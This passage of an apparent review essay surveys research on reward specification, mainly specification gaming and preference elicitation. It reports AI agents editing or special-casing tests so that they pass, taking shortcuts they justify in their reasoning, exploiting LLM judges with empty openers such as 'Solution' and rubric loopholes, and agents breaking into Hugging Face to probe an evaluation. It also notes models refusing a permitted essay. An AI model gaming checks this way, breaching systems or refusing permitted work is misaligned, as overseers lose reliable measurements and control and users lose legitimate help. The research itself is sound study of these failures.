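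Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that this document does not settle. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set two of these values against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising the board a 50% saving from cloud computing, with no caveats. Twelve chatbots answered the requests, and a model rated how far each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The chatbots differed substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

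The researchers then had three models judge whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The majority of judges faulted all five answers in 0.7% of scenarios where the five models behaved alike, and in 9.7% of those where they differed most. When very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable option. For example, if a user asks for risky information that could serve legitimate research, answering may breach the safety rules, while refusing may breach the principle of assuming good intentions.

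Models sometimes share a failure even when the specification's text is not at fault. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the Model Spec, models should provide perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and one of its worked examples, about a tobacco company, is similar. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues see a tension between principles here, but a simpler explanation is that the models did not follow a fairly clear instruction.

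In other cases, the Model Spec permitted too many different answers. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed all the answers, so the Model Spec was too underspecified to separate the more useful ones from the rest.

The judges also disagreed with each other. They flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of 5,000 answers as problematic, or 40% on average. Two judges who each flagged 40% at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of answers. The actual pairs agreed on about 72%, so their agreement beyond chance was

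(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge found nothing false in it. Another held that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. The researchers checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than mistakes.

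The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these rates do not describe everyday use. Even in a random sample of them, all five models passed 76% of the time. But a reward is most useful in cases where a model has to give something up, and the judge's interpretation determined the result in many of those cases.

### How many choices fit in a few sentences?

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual procedure by starting with people's choices between pairs of answers and searching for a short constitution that would reproduce them. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice. The algorithm merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the choices and keeps the best, usually five. A judge given only these principles then labels the pairs again, and the share of labels that match the original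 choices measures how much of the information in those choices the principles preserve.

| Choices to reproduce | Judge without a constitution | Judge with a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices in the AlpacaEval dataset | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same choices, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Three invented rules, such as preferring cats to dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| People from one region who liked a particular model | 58.3% | 77.2% |
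| People from another region who disliked a particular model | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The constitution did not help on the ordinary AlpacaEval choices. The choices of the judge, GPT-4o, already mostly matched the majority's, and focusing on a few principles may have led it to give others too little weight. Reversing the choices tests the text more directly, because the judge can no longer rely on its defaults. The constitution then raised agreement by almost 40 points, although simply reversing every choice the judge made without a constitution would have produced slightly higher agreement, about 73%. Agreement was 61% with five times as much data, so too few examples does not seem to have been the main problem.

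The invented rules were much easier to recover because three sentences described them completely. Real preferences may take more sentences to describe, and no text could reproduce the inconsistency in people's choices. The results for the invented rules and the two regional groups are somewhat inflated, since the researchers tested each constitution on the same choices used to produce it.

A constitution can predict people's choices well without stating their reasons. Findeis and colleagues point out that different lists of principles can fit the same data equally well. They ran the search six times on the ordinary AlpacaEval choices, and three of the resulting constitutions included a principle that favoured wordy or redundant answers. Few people would list that as something they want. A stakeholder who read the constitution could delete that principle, but removing the same bias from a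 reward model's millions of parameters would be much harder.

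## How do agents exploit gaps in a written specification?

A reward function built from an incomplete description is a proxy for the true reward that the stakeholder has in mind. Training raises the agent's return under the proxy, which usually raises the true return too, because the two rewards score most behaviour similarly. Specification gaming happens when behaviour scores well under the proxy but poorly under the true reward. The agent doesn't have to notice this gap, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well under the proxy.

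### When can a proxy be gamed?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the average return. Moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement under the proxy but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a proxy reward of 1 point per room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is always worth more to the owner too. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3. The proxy is then hackable, because the robot can raise its score by choosing rooms that are worth less to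 the owner. As a rule of thumb, leaving out details is safe only if together they matter less than any single detail the description includes.

A hackable proxy can still lead to good behaviour. A robot with time to clean all three rooms gets the highest score under both the proxy and the true reward. The proxy leads to the wrong choice only if the robot can't clean them all, for example because its battery lasts for either the kitchen or the other two rooms.

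Even the safe case depends on the robot making no random choices. Suppose the kitchen is worth 2 again, and the robot always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten. This policy averages 1.1 under the proxy and 1.15 under the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. The proxy values the attic and the kitchen equally, so occasionally cleaning the bedroom as well as the attic is enough to make the worse policy score higher under the proxy.

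Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent may choose among all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score well under the proxy doesn't remove the problem. So a description that falls even slightly short of the true reward isn't guaranteed to be unhackable.

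They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal, however small, including those involving policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing reward gives a low score to a robot that solves climate change instead, but no robot is likely to discover that behaviour while learning to wash dishes.

### Why stronger optimisation makes small errors worse

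A flaw in a proxy can stay hidden until an agent is capable enough to exploit it. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy reward is its speed v, in rooms per hour, but the owner also loses v²/8 to breakages. The true reward is then v − v²/8, which is 1.5 at two rooms per hour, 2 at four, 1.5 at six and 0 at eight. If the robot can't exceed four rooms per hour, the proxy works because going faster always increases the true reward. A robot that can reach eight would double its proxy score but leave the owner with no net benefit.

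Language models follow a similar pattern. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues, in which training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted reward model.

Pan and colleagues studied the effect in 2022, using an Atari game and the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested EARS. In each of nine cases, Pan's team trained agents on a flawed proxy and measured the true reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

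| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Cases in which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong or missing concerns | Average speed instead of travel time | 3 of 4 |
| Measurement too narrow | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once their networks reached a certain size. One proxy rewarded the average speed of all cars near a motorway entrance, although the true aim was short journeys. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop those cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then kept their speed, so the average rose while the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress.

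In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the penalty for early tightening. Larger networks tightened earlier, which kept both critical cases and average restrictions low but failed under the true reward. In the insulin simulator, the proxy measured health risk and the true reward measured cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, this time without an abrupt change. In both cases, someone with different priorities might prefer the larger network's policy, so the results count as gaming only if we accept the true reward that the researchers chose.

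The table suggests that a missing concern is more dangerous than a wrong weight. That would be encouraging, because realistic descriptions name most concerns but leave the weights open. However, nine hand-picked cases can't establish this, and larger errors in the weights might have done more damage.

Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards in nearly every case they examined, including cases where training on the proxy reduced the true reward. The correlation was weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training. Checking a sample of runs for a positive correlation would therefore have missed most of the problems, and TAC has the same weakness.

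### Exploiting code

An agent can game a written specification by exploiting the code that a model writes from it, the model that judges the results, or the wording itself.

Wang and colleagues identified a weakness in generated reward code called reward flooding, in which small bonuses outweigh the goal. On a key-and-door task, one reward function gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of runs. Giving a bonus only once, such as for picking up the key, prevents this accumulation but may still change which behaviour is best.

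Their automatic check for this problem flags agents that average more than 0.5 points but succeed in fewer than 20% of runs. In a small test on another task, the success rate rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed the check, probably because false alarms had led the model to rewrite working code. Like Eureka, the check needs a separate measure of success.

Coding agents often work from two specifications, a description in words and tests that run the finished program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the two contradict each other. In one task, the description asks for a function that counts certain numbers within a range. The correct count for 10 to 20 is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers told the agents to prioritize the description over the tests, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated.

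On realistic tasks involving several files, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that treated the tested case as an exception. More capable models generally cheated more on the realistic tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

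The rates above come from tasks with no honest way to pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead used tasks that offer tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Across 13 models, the rate of gaming ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of the episodes with gaming, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification, and Thaman suggests that models often treat the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Models that almost never gamed the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a low rate on standard tasks is weak evidence that a model won't game harder ones.

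Tests can also fail to capture what a task is for. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that passed an automatic check on reasoning problems without doing the reasoning it was meant to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The research organisation METR concluded that the agents' main apparent motive was to understand how an evaluation scored them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

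### Exploiting the judge

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a flaw in their judge when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it decided they matched. The model in training ended up writing only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding them.

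In a later test on questions from many subjects, this judge accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer about 69% of the time. If a model can answer half the questions correctly and the judge grades real answers without error, the model earns an average reward of 0.5 by answering honestly and about 0.69 by writing "Solution" every time.

The researchers tried ten answers of this kind, including a blank space and a colon. The table shows how often several judges accepted them on the same questions.

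| Judge | Average | Most successful empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The retrained judge was trained on 20,000 extra examples of answers that stopped after the first sentence, with "No" as the correct verdict. So this particular fault is largely fixable. Taking a majority vote was not a reliable defence, since repeated verdicts from one model can share the same mistake.

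Judges also make subtler errors when they grade with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions. They compared GPT-4o mini, the judge Gunjal and colleagues had used, with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge. A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

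At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just started to receive credit for. They calculated the exploitation rate, the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected. If a model gained credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejected 65, the rate would be 65%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
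|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. During training, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger difference than the nine-point gap suggests. Training produces more and more of the answers that trigger a judge's mistakes, so a test on ordinary answers doesn't show how often the judge will make mistakes during training.

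The judges' most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only one part of a criterion, for example by naming a drug but not its dose. They also gave credit for claims that weren't in the answer, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The two judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports another problem, in which answers gained credit for including statements that they were correct or satisfied the rubric. Scores fell when a judge regraded the answers with instructions not to reward such statements by themselves.

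A developer with only a weak judge might still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled the ones it wrote when the rubric was in its prompt. Within each training run, this similarity correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher. With the weak judge, it peaked midway through training, as the panel's scores did, while the judge's own scores kept rising.

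### Exploiting the wording

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical questions when it saw the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

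About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or disclaimer, and only about 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for including particular facts and one for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 5 out of 10, while a long answer with seven of the facts and a dangerous error scores 7. Rubric writers can hardly list every way an answer could mislead, though they can list what a good answer should contain.

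This imbalance may not be the only cause, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not test rubrics with more criteria about errors. They also trained only one model for each combination of settings, and the judges that worked without rubrics were also language models. When these judges compared overall quality, the stronger judge reduced the decline from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions.

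The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations Gunjal and colleagues tested on. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight is for including something, so it can miss the same loss of quality. The gains Gunjal and colleagues reported may be real, but they don't show that people would find the answers better overall.

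*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar result for medical consultations. Training with a rubric raised the model's coverage of the required content by 5 points but lowered its appropriateness score by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. This happened in every one of several repeated training runs and at both model sizes. The appropriateness criteria were not part of the training reward, so a developer who watched only that reward would have seen steady progress. Two judge models from different families, working without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

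A model can also learn to neglect a concern that the rubric includes. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose, because training favoured the aspects with the most criteria. If six criteria ask for medical detail and one asks for a kind tone, a model can gain more points by adding detail than it loses by being curt. Constitutional AI has a related problem, because repeating a principle gives it more weight. One of Xia and colleagues' remedies is to compare answers separately on each aspect, so that an aspect's weight no longer depends on how many criteria it has.

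*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead omits random criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to adapt to one fixed list. This can't add missing criteria, so it offers little help with concerns the stakeholder forgot.

### Do instructions not to cheat help?

Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions for short coding tasks with contradictory tests. In all four, they told the agent not to modify the tests. In the loosest version, they also asked it to pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain the problem if a test conflicted with the description, and not to work around it.

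GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as high as 92% with the looser wordings to 1% with the strictest. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, it fell from above 85% to 33%. Performance on the original tasks did not differ significantly across the four wordings. With only the request to pass every test removed, both models still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest wording probably worked better because it told the agent what to do when the two specifications disagreed.

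On the realistic tasks with several files, strict wording had a much smaller effect. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. This may be partly because the agents could not stop after a failed attempt. The system reported the failed tests and required another attempt, up to a fixed limit.

When the researchers let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A stakeholder could write a similar instruction, telling the system to stop and ask if the aims conflict, without knowing how to weight those aims. It would work only if the system could stop and someone was available to answer.

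Limiting agents' access to the tests also helped. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access preserved their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent other forms of cheating.

These experiments tested finished models that received no reward for passing. During training, successful cheating would earn a reward, so an instruction not to cheat might lose its effect over time.

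A model that learns to game tasks in training may also misbehave in other ways, as happened in research cited by *Conditional misalignment* (2026) in which the gamed tasks were harmless. One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, when the instruction is absent. But the paper warns that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour, which then reappears in particular contexts. A developer who tests the model only in ordinary situations could therefore wrongly conclude that a change of wording had worked.

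## Can questions, comparisons and corrections supply what the text lacks?

Criticising an outcome is often easier than stating a goal precisely, as Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi observe in *From Words To Rewards* (2026). An official who doesn't know how much weight critical cases should get may still be able to compare two simulated pandemics and pick the one that went better. Elicitation methods rely on this, using comparisons, corrections, examples or questions to learn what a person wants and adjusting the reward after each answer.

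### Choosing the most useful comparison

Most randomly chosen pairs of runs would give a learning program very little information, so active preference learning chooses pairs whose answers are likely to be informative. The program assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each answer. For each candidate pair, it then calculates the expected information gain, which is how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights on average, and selects the pair with the highest value.

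Suppose the program has the realistic lockdown text and considers health weights of 10 and 20 equally likely, with the rest of the formula known. For any pair of runs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the official prefers the first run, p₁₀ if the weight is 10 and p₂₀ if it is 20. The expected gain, in bits, is

gain = H((p₁₀ + p₂₀) / 2) − (H(p₁₀) + H(p₂₀)) / 2

where H is the entropy used earlier to measure disagreement between readings of a rule. It is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for a coin toss. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second subtracts the part that comes from noise in the official's judgement, which reveals nothing about the weight.

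In the table, each run holds one lockdown stage for all 192 days, with a constant share of people critically ill.

| First run / second run | p₁₀ | p₂₀ | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 with 0.1% ill / stage 2 with 0.3% ill | 0.98 | Almost 1 | 0.01 bits |
| Stage 1 with 0.4% ill / stage 2 with 0.2% ill | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.33 bits |
| Stage 0 with 0.8% ill / stage 4 with 0.1% ill | 0.997 | 0.0005 | 0.98 bits |

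Anyone who cares about health at all would choose the first run in the first pair, so there is no point in asking about it. But if the official prefers the open run in the last pair, the probability that the weight is 10 rises from 0.5 to more than 0.999. A few choices can therefore supply the numbers missing from the text, provided that the official can make those choices and the features are right.

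### Asking about what the teaching missed

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to robots that have already learned something from demonstrations. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee may keep the cup upright every time but give little thought to how close it gets to a laptop. A standard program infers from the varying distance that the laptop hardly matters, then uses its first questions to correct that mistake.

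Their method sorts the features into three groups before it asks anything:

- Well-taught features vary little from one demonstration to the next. The program keeps what it has inferred about their weights.
- Underspecified features matter to the task but vary widely. The program discards what it has inferred and starts with no opinion about their weights.
- Irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, get weights close to zero. A language model judges the relevance of each feature ten times, and the majority decides.

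Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so the information-gain formula selects pairs of runs that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and ask them to focus on it when comparing the runs.

In simulation, the robot carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distractors, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the features that mattered. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 runs it ranked highest. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, sorting the features improved on standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The paper's headline figure, "up to 30.8%", is the largest single gap, which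 occurred after four questions in one stove scene with two neglected features.

In these simulations, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, questions with explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as more answers came in. Someone who looks only at the distance to the laptop will always choose the run that stays further away. Ten such answers confirm that distance is good, but they don't show how far the cup may tilt to gain another centimetre. The program kept raising the weight on distance, and because it limits the overall size of the weights, the other weights shrank. Stakeholders' texts mostly leave out how much of one concern to give up for another, and a question that isolates one concern cannot supply this. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the neglected feature becomes clearer, but have not tested this.

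They did test the basic method on 12 people, using the coffee scene. Each person tried four versions of the questioning, with and without the sorted features and with and without the explanation. In each version they answered ten questions about a robot that had not learned about the laptop and ten about one that had not learned to keep away from people, so each person made 80 comparisons. Sorting the features and adding the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, by about the same amount, and using both improved it most.

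Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not feel that explained questions covered the important parts of the task better, and showed no significant preference for them. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally. Both had noticed the problem that appeared in the simulations.

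This was a favourable test. The researchers told participants all four objectives, showed them three good runs before each version, and told the program which features were underspecified. The faulty demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, so participants didn't have to repair their own omissions. In the simulations, the program had to classify the features itself, and it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as underspecified. It then discarded good information and needed several answers to recover it.

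### Asking for another demonstration

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, an earlier paper from the same team, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot name the neglected feature and ask for new demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without comment, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

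Naming the feature raised the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale where the worst and best test runs differ by 1. Asking people for new demonstrations without comment lowered it by 0.018, and asking after showing them the robot's behaviour lowered it by 0.016.

The improvement came more from how the program used the new demonstrations than from their quality. Once the robot had named a feature, the program could treat the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature and the old ones mainly as evidence about the rest. Without this weighting, the new demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the weighting was applied to all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. However, the weighting is justified only if what the person was attending to is known.

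The study also suggests that people can find a correction easy to make and still correct the wrong thing. People who watched the robot's current behaviour often misidentified what it had failed to learn, even though they knew all four objectives. Five of the 12 still liked this condition best, as many as preferred the explanation. One of the five found it easiest to make a small change to an existing path.

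Underspecified texts are ambiguous in the same way as uneven demonstrations. If an official's description never mentions school closures, the official may not mind them or may have forgotten them. Merker and colleagues note that the initial belief could come from natural language instead of demonstrations, but their method for finding neglected features depends on variation between demonstrations, and a single text has none. One substitute might be to have a language model write many reward functions from the text, then ask the official about the weights that vary most between them. EARS already chooses its pairs in a similar way. The official would still not be asked about a concern missing from every reward function.

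### Changing the scene

The environment limits what a comparison can reveal. If every sensible route from a restaurant to a customer is paved, comparing them won't show whether the customer minds a delivery robot crossing the grass. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the program therefore alters the scene in simulation, for instance by turning a paved path into gravel or moving a laptop across a table.

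For each candidate scene, CRED samples possible weights from its current belief and keeps a varied selection. It computes the best run under each set of weights, then finds the pair of runs with the greatest expected information gain. It searches over scenes in this way and keeps the most informative pair it finds. Every run in a question is therefore the best one under some sampled set of weights, which should make it look purposeful.

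In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. One alternative method compared random runs in random scenes, and the other compared variations on the program's current best guess. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the true one.

| Task | CRED | Random runs in random scenes | Variations on the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
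| Carrying a cup across a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random runs on the table task. Participants also found its comparisons easier, giving them a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for random runs.

Here too the researchers chose the preference. They told participants that the delivery robot should avoid asphalt and that grass might be less energy efficient. The true reward gave penalty weights of 5 to asphalt, 2 to grass and 1 to path length, but nobody could have worked out those ratios from the instructions. This may partly explain the lower scores on the delivery task, where participants had to weigh one surface against another.

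### Letting the person choose the example

A program that chooses its own comparisons can gain at most one bit per answer on average, because it does not know in advance which way the answer will go. Suppose the health weight lies between 0 and 64. Even with perfectly consistent answers, each comparison can at best halve the range, so it takes six comparisons to narrow it to a width of 1. Someone who knew the weight was between 11 and 12 could narrow the range that far with two examples, one ruling out everything below 11 and the other everything above 12.

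*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) describes a system in which a teacher constructs a better and a worse example, and the program learns from the pair. In simulation, an ideal teacher needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to match the true reward well, while a program that chose its own questions needed about 1.6. With 30 features, that is 24 rounds instead of 48.

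The ideal teacher also knows exactly what the program has learned so far. If several people teach in turn without seeing each other's lessons, they repeat what the program already knows. With four simulated teachers taking turns, the number of rounds needed per feature rose to about 1.1. It fell to about 0.95 when the program started each turn with a statement of what it had learned, chosen to correct that teacher's outdated view of what it knew.

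The researchers tested these statements with 101 people who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant alternated with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they could not see. The tailored statements led to a better final match with the true reward than either no statements or statements that summarised the program's average belief. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-participant differences respectively. When the researchers counted only the contribution of participants' own lessons, tailored statements did better than none but not significantly better than the summaries.

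Participants also tried conditions in which the program chose the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni do not analyse those results, so the study does not show whether real people teach faster by choosing examples than by answering the program's questions. Every participant also had a picture of the correct table. An official who knew that the health weight was between 11 and 12 could put that in the text. Choosing examples helps people who can recognise the right outcome but cannot express it as weights, and laying a table fits that description much better than setting a lockdown.

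### Criticism in words

A comparison leaves out most of what a person noticed. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had 26 people comment on an agent's path across a small grid with landmarks such as a clock and a couch. Participants could see the correct path, which was hidden from the agent. A language model translated each comment into labels for particular cells, so "Go above the clock" marked the cell above the clock as good, even if the agent had never been there.

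Each trial allowed four rounds of feedback. The researchers then checked how often the learned reward led the agent along exactly the right path.

| Feedback | Exact match after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between two paths | 0% |
| Comments, with no advice on phrasing | 0% |
| Comments, with advice on phrasing | 25.5% |
| True label for every cell visited | 25.0% |

The advice was only two short paragraphs long, but it made a large difference. Without it, people wrote instructions such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which were useless because the language model had no information about the path or the star. They also referred to earlier attempts that were not in the prompt. The advice was to describe positions relative to the landmarks and to say which parts of the path were good or bad. Even with the advice, about 30% of the resulting labels were wrong.

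An exact match is a demanding test, and comparisons also reduced the number of wrong steps. But the gain from the advice suggests that stakeholders need to know something about the system before their criticism is useful. Users of QuickLAP, which combined speech with steering, and FLEX, which used typed corrections, needed less instruction because they could point to a fault in movement they had just seen.

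### Open questions and browsing

All the methods so far assume that someone has already chosen the features. An open question can bring up a concern that those features leave out. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had language models interview people about what they wanted in content recommendation, email address checking and moral judgements. The interviews often produced more useful information than prompts people wrote themselves or examples they labelled. Participants also reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of.

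Asking stakeholders questions is the most direct way to find cases they forgot to mention. An interviewer could ask the official whether it matters if restrictions tighten while infections are low, a concern the official might never have written down. But the interviewer can only raise cases the language model generates, and a reply such as "yes, that would be very unpopular" still doesn't specify how much weight the reward function should give that concern.

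Later work has tried to make the questions more systematic. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa et al., 2024) uses a language model to propose features and word the questions, and an information-gain calculation to choose what to ask. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri et al., 2024) trains a language model to ask better questions by practising on users played by another model. Such practice is easy to arrange, but a simulated user answers from a complete profile, whereas a real official may decide on an answer only when asked.

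People who don't yet know what they want may do better to browse the options first. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to choose, according to their own preferences, the videos, sounds and head movements a small household robot would use to signal what it was doing. Participants could answer questions that offered three options at a time, or browse a library of thousands of behaviours and try out any that looked interesting.

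On average, each participant answered about 15 questions and tried about 73 behaviours. A question took 27 seconds and a trial 9 seconds. The researchers learned features from which behaviours people tried and which they ignored, and these features helped to predict the choices of 42 other people. So browsing can reveal which qualities matter to people before anyone has named them. But it needs a large stock of finished behaviours that are all safe and all do the job, which a designer doesn't have for a new task.

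### How far to trust the answers

The information-gain formula does not account for whether a person can judge the pair it selects. The most informative lockdown comparison above pairs six months of the strictest rules with six months of no rules. An official who sees 0.8% of the population critically ill throughout may think of the resulting deaths, or may not believe the scenario. In either case, the program would attribute the answer to the health weight. EARS has the same problem because it samples totals for imagined runs that may be impossible.

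Simulated users cannot reveal which comparisons people would find hard to interpret, because they answer a strange comparison as reliably as a sensible one. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, random runs in random scenes were competitive with CRED on the delivery task. But real participants found such runs harder to interpret, and their answers led to worse rewards.

Showing people only realistic, acceptable behaviour creates a different problem, because a program has to show them some bad behaviour to learn how bad it is. Merker and colleagues point out that a real robot needs a safety filter before it can act out behaviour for people to compare, and that reward models learned from filtered behaviour overrate behaviour that people would reject. They therefore showed participants simulated runs.

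People's answers also depend on how the question is put. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of changing how people compare runs: showing them the quantities that a preference model is based on, training them to follow a particular model, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects on people's answers. Suppose one simulated government acts sensibly but suffers an unlucky outbreak, while another acts recklessly and happens to avoid one. The second is the right answer to "Which run turned out better?" but the wrong answer to "Which government made better decisions?" An algorithm designed for answers to one of these questions will learn the wrong weights if people are answering the other.

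The paper presents this as an opportunity, because a designer who knows which model the algorithm assumes can word the question to match. It aims to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is harder to maintain when the person has no settled view. Naming the laptop in a question may remind people of something they care about, or lead them to give it more weight than they would on reflection, and the answers look the same in both cases.

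Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them. Suppose an official cannot rank a strict policy against a loose one. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to the strict policy, such as one day less of lockdown, should make it the better choice. An official who still cannot rank them does not consider them equal. No set of weights can represent this, because weights give every run a single score.

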